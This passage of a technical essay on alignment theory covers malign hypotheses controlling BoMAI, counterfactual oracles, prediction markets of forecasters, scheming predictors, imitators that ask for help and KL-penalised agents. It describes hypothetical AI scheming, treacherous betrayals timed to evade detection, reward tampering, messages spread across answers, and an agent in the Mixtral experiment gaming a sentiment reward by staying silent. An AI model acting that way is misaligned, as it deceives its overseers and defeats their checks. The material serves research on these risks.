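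Cohen conceded the point. He put the chance that consequentialists dominated the draft at about one in five, which he called very high for all practical purposes. He didn't go higher because he still found his assumption about natural priors fairly plausible. Christiano asked whether he thought the argument was wrong or that it didn't apply. Cohen answered that the argument was about a mixture of models, and that consequentialists would find it harder to have the single most probable model. He expected their methods of gaining weight to be elegant, so that a program could use the same methods without the consequentialists. Christiano saw no reason for the methods to be simple. He also doubted that choosing the most probable model helped, since the chosen model is more or less a random draw from the prior.

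Cohen considered penalising computation in the first stage as well. With the constants he suggested, the penalty would be one bit for about every 130 steps, or 7.6 million bits for simulating a civilisation for a billion steps. The May 2019 version instead based the prior on the number of states in the machine.

The published version by Cohen and colleagues penalizes memory use during an episode but not computation time, so most of the argument about slowness no longer applies to it. Like the misreporting model, the aliens could do their thinking between episodes and would then need only a compact predictor. Suppose this predictor uses 1,000 cells of memory and the true model uses 10,000. With $\beta = 0.5$, the memory penalty alone gives the aliens a 9,000-bit lead. If the true model gains one bit per episode through better predictions, it needs 9,000 episodes to catch up. The lemma that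 excludes large models does not help, because it excludes only models that use more memory than the true one.

### What a false prediction costs

In the other reply to Dai, which concerned the data, Christiano argued that the alien, like the stored-number model, loses weight each time it causes trouble, so it can do so only a finite number of times.

The loss can be large. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the alien's hypothesis over an accurate rival. The alien then makes a false prediction, and gives a probability of 0.05 to what actually happens, while the rival gives it 0.5. The new odds are

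$$\frac{4}{1}\times\frac{0.05}{0.5} = \frac{0.4}{1}.$$

The alien's share of the weight falls from 80% to about 29%, and BoMAI plans with the rival from the next episode on. If the rival is the true model, the alien can't expect to recover, because on average no hypothesis gains weight relative to the true model. If the rival is only a crude approximation, it can. For example, if the alien again assigns probability 0.6 to what happens in each episode and the rival assigns 0.5, the alien has more weight than the rival after six episodes.

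A malign hypothesis with a large initial lead can betray several times and still be ahead. In the earlier example with program lengths of 485 and 500 bits, the malign hypothesis began with about 33,000 times the weight of the intended one. If each betrayal cuts that ratio by a factor of ten, the malign hypothesis is still ahead by about 3 to 1 after four betrayals and falls behind after the fifth.

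This cost applies only when the alien makes a false prediction about something BoMAI does. Suppose it wants the operator to read a particular persuasive message. It predicts, with probability 0.9, that he will enter a reward of 1 after reading it. He really is that easy to persuade, so the accurate rival also gives 0.9. BoMAI sends the message, the operator enters 1, and the odds become

$$\frac{4}{1}\times\frac{0.9}{0.9} = \frac{4}{1}.$$

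The alien has lost nothing. It may still need to make false predictions about other messages that would have earned as much, but it loses nothing by that either, as in Shah's model. Christiano's rule therefore protects against an alien that has to surprise BoMAI, but not against one whose plan works exactly as it predicted.

The mind hack, which Dai had imagined as the moment of betrayal, may involve no betrayal in Christiano's sense. If hypnosis or something like it is the best way to get reward, as Dai thought almost certain with long enough episodes, then an accurate model would also recommend some form of it, and the alien would only choose which form.

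### Enough data, and one bad episode

The data argument has a stronger form. A predictor that uses the universal prior eventually does as well as any computable predictor, so a hypothesis can keep its weight forever only if it matches the truth on everything tested against the data. An alien behind such a hypothesis can't use its tested predictions for influence, because it has no freedom to change them. This is a good reason to expect malign hypotheses to become harmless in the long run if nobody acts on the machine's predictions. But BoMAI acts on its predictions, and it can choose between messages that would all earn the reward it expects.

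The published theorem defines accuracy over the whole future, so a hypothesis that has been right for a million episodes but is likely to make a serious false prediction in the next one counts as inaccurate. The theorem guarantees that BoMAI eventually stops planning with models like this. But nobody can identify them from their records, because an alien waiting to betray has the same record as an honest predictor.

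If enough data would remove the aliens, the designer could collect it before BoMAI makes any choices. Cohen considered letting the mentor choose every action for the first $E$ episodes. The stored-number model would then have lost by the time BoMAI took over, but this would not make the most probable model accurate about BoMAI's own behavior in advance. Cohen found that a larger $E$ also delays the episode at which the most probable model becomes accurate, so there would be a period after the handover when it might not be benign. He took some comfort from the fact that a model would have to be "confused" to be dangerous in this period, like a self-driving car that makes a mistake. That comparison doesn't fit Dai's alien, which knows the true answer and gives a false one on purpose.

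Dai asked how long BoMAI would take to become benign. Cohen had no bound, but didn't think the time was impractically long. He referred Dai to an appendix that he hadn't yet thought through carefully. The draft had suggested that, because BoMAI becomes benign with probability 1, "everything is conspiring to make the agent benign" throughout its life. Dai thought this would be misleading if aliens could control BoMAI early on. Cohen agreed, but didn't expect aliens to control it.

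Dai thought the length of the wait might not matter in practice, since one bad episode might be enough. He wanted a guarantee that covered every episode, or a limit on the total harm. Christiano had expressed a similar reservation when he gave the data argument, which assumes that people can run enough episodes before anything bad happens. If the alien succeeds once and the operator leaves the room to carry out its plan, its hypothesis loses weight too late to help.

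All these replies work on one of the two factors that determine the alien's position:

$$\text{current odds} = \text{prior odds}\times\frac{\text{probability the alien gave to the history}}{\text{probability the rival gave to it}}.$$

The arguments about length, speed and memory concern the prior odds, and the data argument concerns the fraction. Neither quantity depends on the reward horizon. Cutting the episode from a thousand steps to one makes BoMAI stop counting later rewards, but it does not change the alien's odds.

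Shorter episodes limit how long an alien keeps control after a false prediction. BoMAI doesn't change models during an episode, so an alien that makes a false prediction at the first of a thousand steps still controls the other 999. With one-step episodes, BoMAI would switch to the rival immediately. That would stop an alien that needs a long conversation, with false predictions along the way, to win the operator over, but not one that could win the operator over with a single message, because it would finish before BoMAI switched.

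## Oracles scored on one answer at a time

Shorter episodes don't stop an alien that needs only one message, so a designer might instead change which messages earn a reward. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed doing this for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. People read most of the oracle's answers, but it earns a score only for the ones that nobody reads.

### Forecasts that come true because people read them

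*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case for the oracle's abilities, in which at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would then give that answer.

A forecast can also change the event it describes without such persuasion. In their example, an oracle forecasts a company's profit. If nobody reads the forecast, the company earns 6. If investors and customers read a forecast $o$, the company earns 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast, or $4.2 + 0.6\,o$. The table compares three forecasts, with the squared error as the penalty.

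| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Penalty | Profit if nobody reads it | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 6 | 20.25 |

Under ordinary scoring, the best answer for a forecast that people read is 10.5, the only forecast that comes true once it is public. A learning system can reach 10.5 without planning to. If it starts at 6 and always forecasts the last profit it saw, its forecasts run 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and on towards 10.5. With other kinds of feedback, the forecasts never settle. If 100 people like a bar but avoid crowds, so that attendance is 100 minus the forecast, a system that starts at 30 and follows the same rule will alternate between 30 and 70 forever.

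Scoring each answer separately does not remove an oracle's incentive to influence the outcome it forecasts. For example, a bank might have a 2% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of survival leaves that chance unchanged, but publishing a forecast of failure makes depositors withdraw their money, and the bank certainly fails. An oracle whose only goal is to be right this time forecasts failure, because that forecast is always right, while a forecast of survival is right 98% of the time.

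### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle relies on an "erasure event", $E$, which happens at random with a small probability. If $E$ happens, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was. If $E$ doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and people read the answer only after that.

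Let $F$ be the quantity in question, and let $I_E$ be 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is $R = I_E\,S(F,o)$, where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, a score with the highest expected value when the forecast equals the expected value of $F$. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E].$$

The factor $P(E)$ is the same for every answer, so even a 1% chance of erasure leaves their ranking unchanged. Nobody reads $o$ when $E$ happens, so $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E,o) = \mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$, and the best answer is $o = \mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$, which is 6 for the company and a 2% chance of failure for the bank. An answer gains no reward by persuading people to release the oracle. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) includes a causal diagram of this design, in which the actual state of the world has no influence on the oracle's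 reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it.

The drawback is that published forecasts are wrong whenever publishing them changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 fictional companies whose profits, when no one read the forecast, ranged from 0 to 25. Its error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. By their formula, even a perfect counterfactual forecaster would have a mean squared error of about 19 on the published forecasts. The experiment shows that this scoring trains the network to predict profits as they would be if no one read the forecast. It doesn't test the safety claim, because the network was far too simple to manipulate anyone.

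The mismatch is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts they can prevent from coming true, and ordinary scoring would penalise a warning that worked. It also describes a variant where erasures happen only in the model that the oracle plans with. If people read every real answer, however, no data ever test the oracle's beliefs about the unread case. Its forecasts are then off-policy predictions, and a malign hypothesis can make false ones without being penalised.

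Real erasures need precautions too. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to carry out the treatment after an erasure so that there is an outcome to score. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. Suppose two counterfactual oracles forecast the company's profit, and whenever one answer is erased, people read the other. Each oracle then forecasts a profit of 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast, and the two forecasts are consistent only if both are 10.5. A commenter on Dai's post about these oracles worried that rival groups, each with its own oracle for the stock market, could create this situation by accident.

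Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers they believe are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that its reward cover one answer at a time, because an oracle that cared about later answers could spread a dangerous message over several harmless ones. As with BoMAI, a malign hypothesis could spread a message this way even when the reward covers only one answer. If the list has 32 answers, the hypothesis controls at most 5 bits per answer, but up to 1,000 bits over 200 answers.

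### Training on a random sample of questions

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated Armstrong's design in machine learning terms. An erasure means that the current question becomes a training example. The training is supervised, meaning a simple formula compares the answer with a correct label, and the oracle must not influence how people produce that label. It is also online, so it continues for as long as people use the oracle.

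The random selection matches an idea from Christiano's essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the system can't predict which answers will become training data, it can't behave differently on them, so good behaviour in training carries over to use. This guarantee is strong for average behaviour but weak for rare events. With a 1% chance of erasure, people read on average 99 harmful answers before training catches the first one, however rare harmful answers are.

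In this respect the design is worse than BoMAI, where a patient alien always loses some weight when it makes a false prediction about a chosen action. If an alien inside a counterfactual oracle lies about one decisive question, there is a 99% chance that people read the lie and no training follows.

Dai listed this kind of problem among the remaining ones. The oracle might come to believe that simulators, or a hostile government or AI on the real Earth, will at some point take control of its training signal, and it might answer accordingly. Its approximate model of a person might also have values that no person has. Dai therefore thought it "wrong or misleading" to call the designs safe.

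Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a physical machine computes the score, and the oracle might tamper with it. Christiano replied that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error, doesn't optimise for tampering. Dai pointed out that training could still produce either a system that tries to reduce the true distance between its answer and the label, or one that tries to reduce the number the machine computes. Like the operator-entry and stored-number models, these two systems can't be told apart using data without tampering, and scoring fewer answers doesn't help.

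Dai then saw that even the first system might try to change the label. The designers would need a system that reduces its error while ignoring its influence on the label, and Dai called such a system "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

### How a system could come to care about later questions

The oracle described so far has no stake in later questions, but some of the discussion under Dai's post was about whether training could give it one. A commenter, Ofer, described a learning rule that depends only on the current episode. The rule leaves the system unchanged if it succeeds and replaces all its parameters with random ones if it fails.

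This rule favors systems that look ahead. Suppose one system succeeds in 90% of episodes and so lasts ten episodes on average, while another also makes later episodes easier, succeeds in 99.9%, and lasts a thousand. Even if only one random draw in a hundred produces the second kind, it will be in use about half the time. Christiano answered that the rule isn't really episodic, since it optimizes total performance. Dai had not found this obvious and asked how anyone could tell. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether the algorithm is more likely to produce a policy if that policy helps future episodes.

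Gradient descent passes this test more easily. Suppose an oracle can give up 1 point of accuracy now to make the next question 3 points easier. The update after the current question reflects only the lost point, so it pushes the parameters away from the sacrifice. The update after the next question treats that question as given, so it doesn't reinforce the behaviour that made it easier. Ofer accepted that his argument didn't apply to gradient descent, though he thought it still applied to evolutionary algorithms.

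Hubinger distinguished two ways a system could still end up caring about later episodes. One is population-based training, in which developers train many copies, keep those with the best records and discard the rest. A copy that makes the sacrifice gains 2 points net per question, so the developers keep it. Hubinger calls this an outer alignment failure because the developers have rewarded the long-term behaviour.

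The other way needs no such reward. Training might produce a system with an internal optimizer, a part that searches for outputs that serve some goal. That goal might extend past the episode because long-term goals are simpler or easier to find. Hubinger calls this an inner alignment failure and found it "quite plausible".

Dai doubted that gradient descent would leave an oracle planning beyond the current question. Some parameters probably control how far ahead the system plans, so training could keep reducing the horizon until it reached that question. Hubinger replied that ordinary reinforcement learning discounts rewards from step to step within an episode but has no parameter for rewards after the episode ends. An agent in the real world, where one episode affects the next, might naturally extend the same discounting past the end. Dai pointed out that an oracle's episode may consist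 of a single answer, with no steps to discount, which seems a good reason to worry less about oracles than about agents. But the training Dai described would shorten the horizon only while looking ahead made answers less accurate, so it wouldn't correct a far-sighted goal that never changed a scored answer.

### A market of forecasters

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story in Abram Demski's series *Partial Agency* (2019), describes a third route. A company's staff argue about whether their general-purpose predictor will manipulate the world. An intern worries about how it will choose between several self-fulfilling forecasts. A mathematician answers that training only moves its outputs closer to what happened, whereas a reinforcement learner would look for whatever got the most reward. An economist compares it to a prediction market, where traders bet on events and those who forecast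 well end up with more money.

In such a market, a trader can profit by causing the event it has bet on. Suppose all but one of the forecasters inside a predictor give a 1% chance to a warehouse fire, and the other gives 50%. If the fire happens, that forecaster's influence grows fifty-fold relative to the rest, and if it doesn't, its influence falls by about half. When the true chance is 1%, these changes cancel out on average. If the forecaster can raise the chance to 30%, its influence is multiplied on average by

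$$0.3\times 50 + 0.7\times\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 15.4.$$

The forecaster gains by making the others forecast worse, so the predictor as a whole may forecast no better than before. No forecaster has to plan this, since one that happened to cause the events it predicted would gain influence in the same way. The gain depends on rivals not knowing about the scheme, because a rival that knew would also predict the fire.

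The argument is weakest in explaining how a forecaster could cause a fire. If the forecaster distorts the predictor's current answer, that answer is usually less accurate, and training weakens the forecaster. It has to use a method that doesn't reduce accuracy, such as choosing between two self-fulfilling forecasts or writing something into a log that people read. Demski put the argument in a story partly to avoid endorsing any character's view. The idea that parts of a neural network compete like traders is still a conjecture.

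Counterfactual scoring blocks some of these schemes because it scores only unread answers, and an unread answer can't cause a fire. But people will read most of Monday's answers, and one of them could cause an event that Tuesday's question is about. The equation $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E,o) = \mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$ covers only the answer being scored, so it doesn't rule this out. The table lists what each way of scoring prevents.

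| Failure | Scoring answers that people read | Scoring only unread answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making the current answer come true | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it, if no other oracle's forecast gets out |
| Giving a worse answer now to make later questions easier | Gradient descent discourages it, and selection on long records rewards it | The same |
| Using an earlier answer to change a later outcome, at no cost in accuracy | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it |
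| One decisive lie by a malign hypothesis | Penalises it afterwards | Usually misses it |

### Whether good predictors have goals

Some researchers argue that a sufficiently good predictor will tend to be a consequentialist even if nobody designs it as one. Prediction itself requires choices, such as which inputs to attend to and when to stop thinking, and training rewards the choices that improve accuracy. On hard problems, a general ability to choose well works better than a list of special tricks, as in Dai's example of the stranded robot. If such a system later discovers that it could also improve its accuracy by getting more computing power or making the world easier to predict, it would naturally extend what it has learned and do so. During training it would look the same as a harmless predictor, at first because it had not discovered these options and later because it understood that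 it was in training.

Critics reply that the argument starts with a fully formed consequentialist in a box, whereas developers build predictors by fitting a model to past data in small steps. A clumsy schemer must therefore come before a perfect one, and it would sometimes mistake training for real use and distort a prediction to influence the world. The distortion would increase its error with no later benefit to offset it, because the past data don't change in response to the model's answers. Training would therefore remove the tendency early. The critics add that a model that predicts well in training and then crashes in use would fit the data as well as a schemer would, so a perfect training record is no particular reason to expect a schemer.

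The critics' reply is strong against a system that learns to manipulate by trial and error. It is weaker if the system first acquires a goal that never affects its training answers and only later becomes able to act on it. Defenders of the original argument admit that they don't know which kind of system training favors, and settling the question will take evidence from trained networks. The reply does not apply to a predictor that uses the universal prior. Such a predictor's hypotheses include, from the start, complete programs that contain reasoners, so it doesn't build the reasoners in small steps.

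## Imitators that ask for help when their hypotheses disagree

How much a malign hypothesis can affect a system's actions depends on how the system combines its hypotheses. BoMAI plans with the most probable one, while an agent that plans with the mixture lets every hypothesis shift its choices a little. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to it. The rest of the time, it asks a human for help.

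The learner receives no rewards, so it has no reward horizon. It watches a human demonstrator and tries to act as the demonstrator would. Its hypotheses are programs that model the demonstrator by reading the history and giving a probability for each possible next action. It doesn't have to predict how the world responds. Nothing resets, and there is no separate training phase, so a mistake can change everything that happens afterwards.

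### Acting on the lowest probability

The learner updates the weights of its models by Bayes' rule, but only on the steps where the demonstrator acts. It then selects a leading set. If $\pi_n$ is the model with the $n$th largest posterior weight, the set is

$$\Pi^{\alpha}_{h}=\Big\{\pi_n : w(\pi_n\mid h)\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n} w(\pi_m\mid h)\Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designer chooses. Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The second model has a third of the combined weight of the first two, so it is in the set. The third has only 9.1% of the combined weight of the first three, so it is out, and so is the fourth. A smaller $\alpha$ lets more models in.

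For each action $a$, the learner uses the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and it asks the demonstrator with the probability $\theta$ that is left over:

$$\pi^{i}(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi^{\alpha}_{h}}\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \theta(h)=1-\sum_a \pi^{i}(a\mid h).$$

Suppose the learner has two leading models. Model 1 gives actions x and y probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and model 2 gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The learner takes x with probability 0.2 and y with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.7. When it asks, the demonstrator chooses, so the overall chance of each action depends on which model is true.

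| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Learner takes it without asking | Overall, if model 1 is true | Overall, if model 2 is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| y | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Suppose the true model gives action y a probability of 0.001 and a malign model gives it 0.99. As long as the true model is in the leading set, the learner takes y without asking with a probability of at most 0.001, even if the malign model has 99% of the posterior weight. If asked, the demonstrator chooses y only 0.1% of the time. The overall chance of any action is therefore at most $1+\theta$ times its chance under the demonstrator, so a single step can at most double it.

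### What a malign model can still do

The doubling leaves a malign model some influence. Suppose the demonstrator would choose between x and y by tossing a coin, and the malign model gives x a probability of 1. The learner takes x on its own half the time, never takes y on its own, and asks the demonstrator the other half of the time. As a result, x happens 75% of the time instead of 50%. But the demonstrator chooses y in a quarter of the steps, and the first such choice refutes the malign model. A malign model that gives x a probability of 0.9 raises the chance of x to only 70%, and it still loses weight on average each time the learner asks.

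Small shifts in the probability of each action can compound over a long sequence. If the learner asks for help with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps, a particular sequence can be at most $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7, times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. If it asks with probability 0.1 at each step, that limit is nearly 14,000. The safety of the design therefore depends on the learner's questions becoming rare.

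A malign model can also give a good action a probability of zero, as the misreporting model did to BoMAI. BoMAI then chose the action that the reasoner wanted, whereas the learner here asks the demonstrator, who may choose the good action. The malign model still has some control over when the learner asks, and it could cause a question at a harmful moment, such as when a car is swerving to avoid a pedestrian and its human driver isn't ready to take over.

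### What the theorems guarantee

The proofs assume that the true model of the demonstrator, $\pi^d$, is among the learner's hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues prove that it then stays in the leading set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)$, where $w(\pi^d)$ is its prior weight. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.0001, the chance that it ever drops out is at most 1%.

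If $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, the bound on questions is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\right]\ \le\ |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\right).$$

The sum on the left is finite, so the probability of asking has to shrink, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. If $\theta_t$ fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of its cubes would be finite, yet the learner would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and keep asking indefinitely.

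The bound is also very large. In the paper's toy example, a travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if it becomes clear that someone is not choosing according to their tastes. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features. The learner has about half a million models of the employee, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem's bound on the sum of cubes is about $2\times10^{50}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit. It does far better than the proof guarantees, at least when the problem is this simple and one of the models is exactly right.

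At one point in the example, the true model assigned a particular recommendation a probability of 0.222, and other leading models assigned it probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444. The learner used the lowest value, 0.111.

The final theorem concerns whole events, such as a disaster that takes many steps. It assumes that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. As the chance of an event under the demonstrator goes to zero, so does its chance under the learner, provided the true model stays in the leading set. The convergence is extremely slow. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.01, $\alpha$ at 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the theorem guarantees that an event's chance under the learner is below 1% only if the demonstrator's chance of causing it is below about one in $10^{34,000,000}$. The useful guarantee is that the learner would never do things the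 demonstrator would never do.

Cohen and colleagues regard their assumptions as the main weaknesses. A real human will never exactly match a program in the learner's collection, and the designer has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the prior weight of the true model. The second weakness matters if malign hypotheses are much simpler than the true one. With $\alpha$ at 0.0001, a true model with only 1/33,000 of a malign rival's weight, as in the earlier invented example, would be outside the leading set, and nothing would then overrule the malign model.

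### How many questions malign models can force

Cohen presented the result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), and claimed that it limits what a "mesa-optimizer", an optimizer that arises inside a learned system, could accomplish. Most of the debate in the comments was about how many questions the imitator would have to ask.

Christiano constructed a hard case with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses about a human, one of them true, and 1,000 decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, all 999 bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different bad hypothesis makes a false prediction, and the remaining 999 hypotheses, including the true one, agree on the right action. The learner always sees 999 hypotheses that agree and one that differs. It can't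 tell whether the one that differs is true or false, so it has to ask every time until it reaches the decision that rules out all the bad hypotheses together.

The number of questions in this case is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Christiano thought that this weight was probably less than $2^{-10^{14}}$, which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

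Cohen agreed that the case was valid, and said that the bound he had proved was worse. But he found the case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world, because most hypotheses that start with more weight than the truth are bad predictors. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, he expected at least half of them to fail on it. If each question removes half of the wrong hypotheses, about a thousand questions are enough even when the true hypothesis has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$. The harder phase begins when the remaining wrong hypotheses can all predict well and err only on purpose. The number of questions needed then depends on how the weight of these treacherous hypotheses compares with the weight of the true one.

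Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes this dependence explicit. It assumes two actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that each predict one action with certainty. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$, and the malign hypotheses have a combined weight of at most $\varepsilon$. The algorithm drops every hypothesis with a weight below $\delta$. At each step, it adds up the weight behind each action among the hypotheses that haven't yet been wrong. It chooses an action if that action leads by more than $\varepsilon$, since the malign hypotheses alone can't produce such a lead, or if the other action has no weight. Otherwise it asks for help.

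At first, a close vote means that the two sides have roughly equal weight, so each question removes about half of what remains. After roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions, the remaining weight is about $\varepsilon$. Each later question removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least $\delta$, so there can be only about $\varepsilon/\delta$ more. The total is of the order of

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

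If the malign hypotheses have a combined weight of 0.01 and the true one has 0.00001, this comes to around a thousand questions. Christiano accepted the analysis for deterministic humans but expected something like $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$ for humans who act partly at random, because a malign model could then hide its interference in small changes to the probabilities.

The disagreement is therefore about $\varepsilon/\delta$. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that this ratio is $2^{100}$ or more, which no number of questions could overcome. If models take a trillion bits to describe, he wouldn't be surprised to find that the intended one takes 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. Cohen guessed that the treacherous model is longer. This is the same dispute as in the argument over simulated aliens, and neither side offered a new calculation.

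Cohen had another reason to expect fewer questions. Some moments are much better for treachery than others, so many malign models would choose the same ones, and a single answer from the human would eliminate them all. The malign models as a group would benefit from spreading out their betrayals to use up the human's time, but no single model would gain by moving to a worse moment. Christiano answered that a moment when the learner is almost certain to ask is a bad moment to betray, so a competent model would choose another one. His answer seems right for models that can predict when the others will betray. Cohen's stronger point is that the number of separate malign models matters more than their weight. One question is enough to refute a single malign model, even one with a million times the weight of the true model, provided the true model is still in the leading set.

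Christiano raised two further problems with Kosoy's proposal. Efficient learning algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so running $\varepsilon/\delta$ of them could take far too much computation. And if many AI systems use the same method, they might all stop and wait for humans at the same moment. Kosoy assumed in the sketch that asking is never dangerous, but noted that this was open to question.

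### The argument that imitators are safe anyway

Cohen and Hutter argue in a later paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction even without a rule for asking for help. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An imitator that did both would be a very poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who claims otherwise needs a careful argument, and they reply to six arguments for the opposite view.

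They answer Christiano with Cohen's earlier argument for the direct program, but leave out its estimates in bits. They add that the beings in Christiano's explanation would have to be willing to make sacrifices for a scheme whose benefits are remote and unverifiable.

They also accuse Christiano of overlooking that the beings, too, need bits to locate the camera. They are right that both sides need these bits, but the earlier count already accounts for them, and the beings' advantage comes from ignoring the records that don't matter to any decision.

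Cohen and Hutter also argue that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, people should believe that a demon is feeding them their own observations. Kosoy had made a similar point in the 2021 discussion and later marked it as wrong. Christiano's reply to Kosoy also applies here. The simplest good predictor that fits on a computer will probably reason about which parts of reality matter for its predictions, but that is no reason to think that reality works the same way.

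Another of the six is the argument that a good predictor tends to become a consequentialist, which here means that the imitator would contain a goal-directed part. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part needs a model of what its actions do. One model covers only the computation up to the point when the prediction is complete, while a second also covers how the computer affects the Earth. Both fit the part's experience equally well, because none of its actions has ever visibly affected anything outside the computation. The first is simpler, since the second needs extra rules that connect actions to a particular machine, so the part should adopt the first and never consider the outside world.

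This gives the inner part a short horizon without the designer setting a limit. The reply is persuasive if training produced that part because it helps with predictions. It doesn't address a reasoner in a simulated world, who had goals before the imitator existed, so Christiano's argument needs a separate answer.

The last argument is that a network might contain a schemer that imitates humans during training, to protect its parameters, and acts on its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter think training would gradually erode such a schemer. The network has to compute somewhere what a human would do, and during training the schemer only approves the result. A constant "yes" would do equally well, so each update can put the schemer's parameters to better use, and a schemer that can only approve or refuse has little control over the updates. Cohen and Hutter consider this argument inconclusive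 because it depends on the network's architecture, and they trust it less than their arguments that don't.

### A limit on how far an agent may stray

Developers rarely use an imitator alone. They usually train a language model to predict human text, then train it further with rewards, while penalising it for straying too far from the original predictor, called the base policy. The measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the agent's own actions of

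$$\log\frac{\text{probability the agent gave to the action}}{\text{probability the base policy gave to it}}.$$

If an agent is certain to take an action that the base policy takes with probability 1/1000, its KL divergence from the base policy is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. The divergence is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that the base policy rules out, so limiting the divergence looks like a strong safeguard if the base policy is a trusted human.

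However, the base policy only imitates the human. Suppose the human would never take some action, but the imitator, after finite experience, still gives it a 1% probability. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the human. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an agent can exploit this gap on a much larger scale when the imitator is a Bayesian mixture with the universal prior.

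The proof pairs every hypothesis about the human with a copy that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ that has never happened before, and from then on predicts that the human follows a plan for nearly maximal reward. The copy takes $\Delta$ more bits to describe, which cover the event, the reward, a number needed to search for the plan, and a small constant. Until $E$ happens, no data can separate the copies from the originals, so the copies keep at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight. Once $E$ has happened, the mixture therefore gives the plan a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$, and an agent that follows the plan diverges from the mixture by at most about $\Delta$ bits.

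If $\Delta$ is 30, the whole plan uses at most about 21 nats of the limit. The agent uses them once, when it switches to the plan, and the amount hardly depends on how many steps the plan takes, so a short horizon doesn't make the limit any stricter. An imitator that sampled from its own predictions would follow such a plan about once in a billion cases, but an agent that maximises reward looks for the plan and raises its probability to nearly 1. The copied hypotheses don't have to contain a reasoner or a goal, because the agent supplies the goal.

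More training data helps very little. The agent has to wait for a new event, and with a longer history, that event has to be more complicated. But the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and Bengio's team compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as the base policy. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and a second model rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each episode of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned the agent 0.5 each time. Most of the nats it used went to the first few silent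 turns, because Mixtral predicted more silence once the silence had begun. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time.

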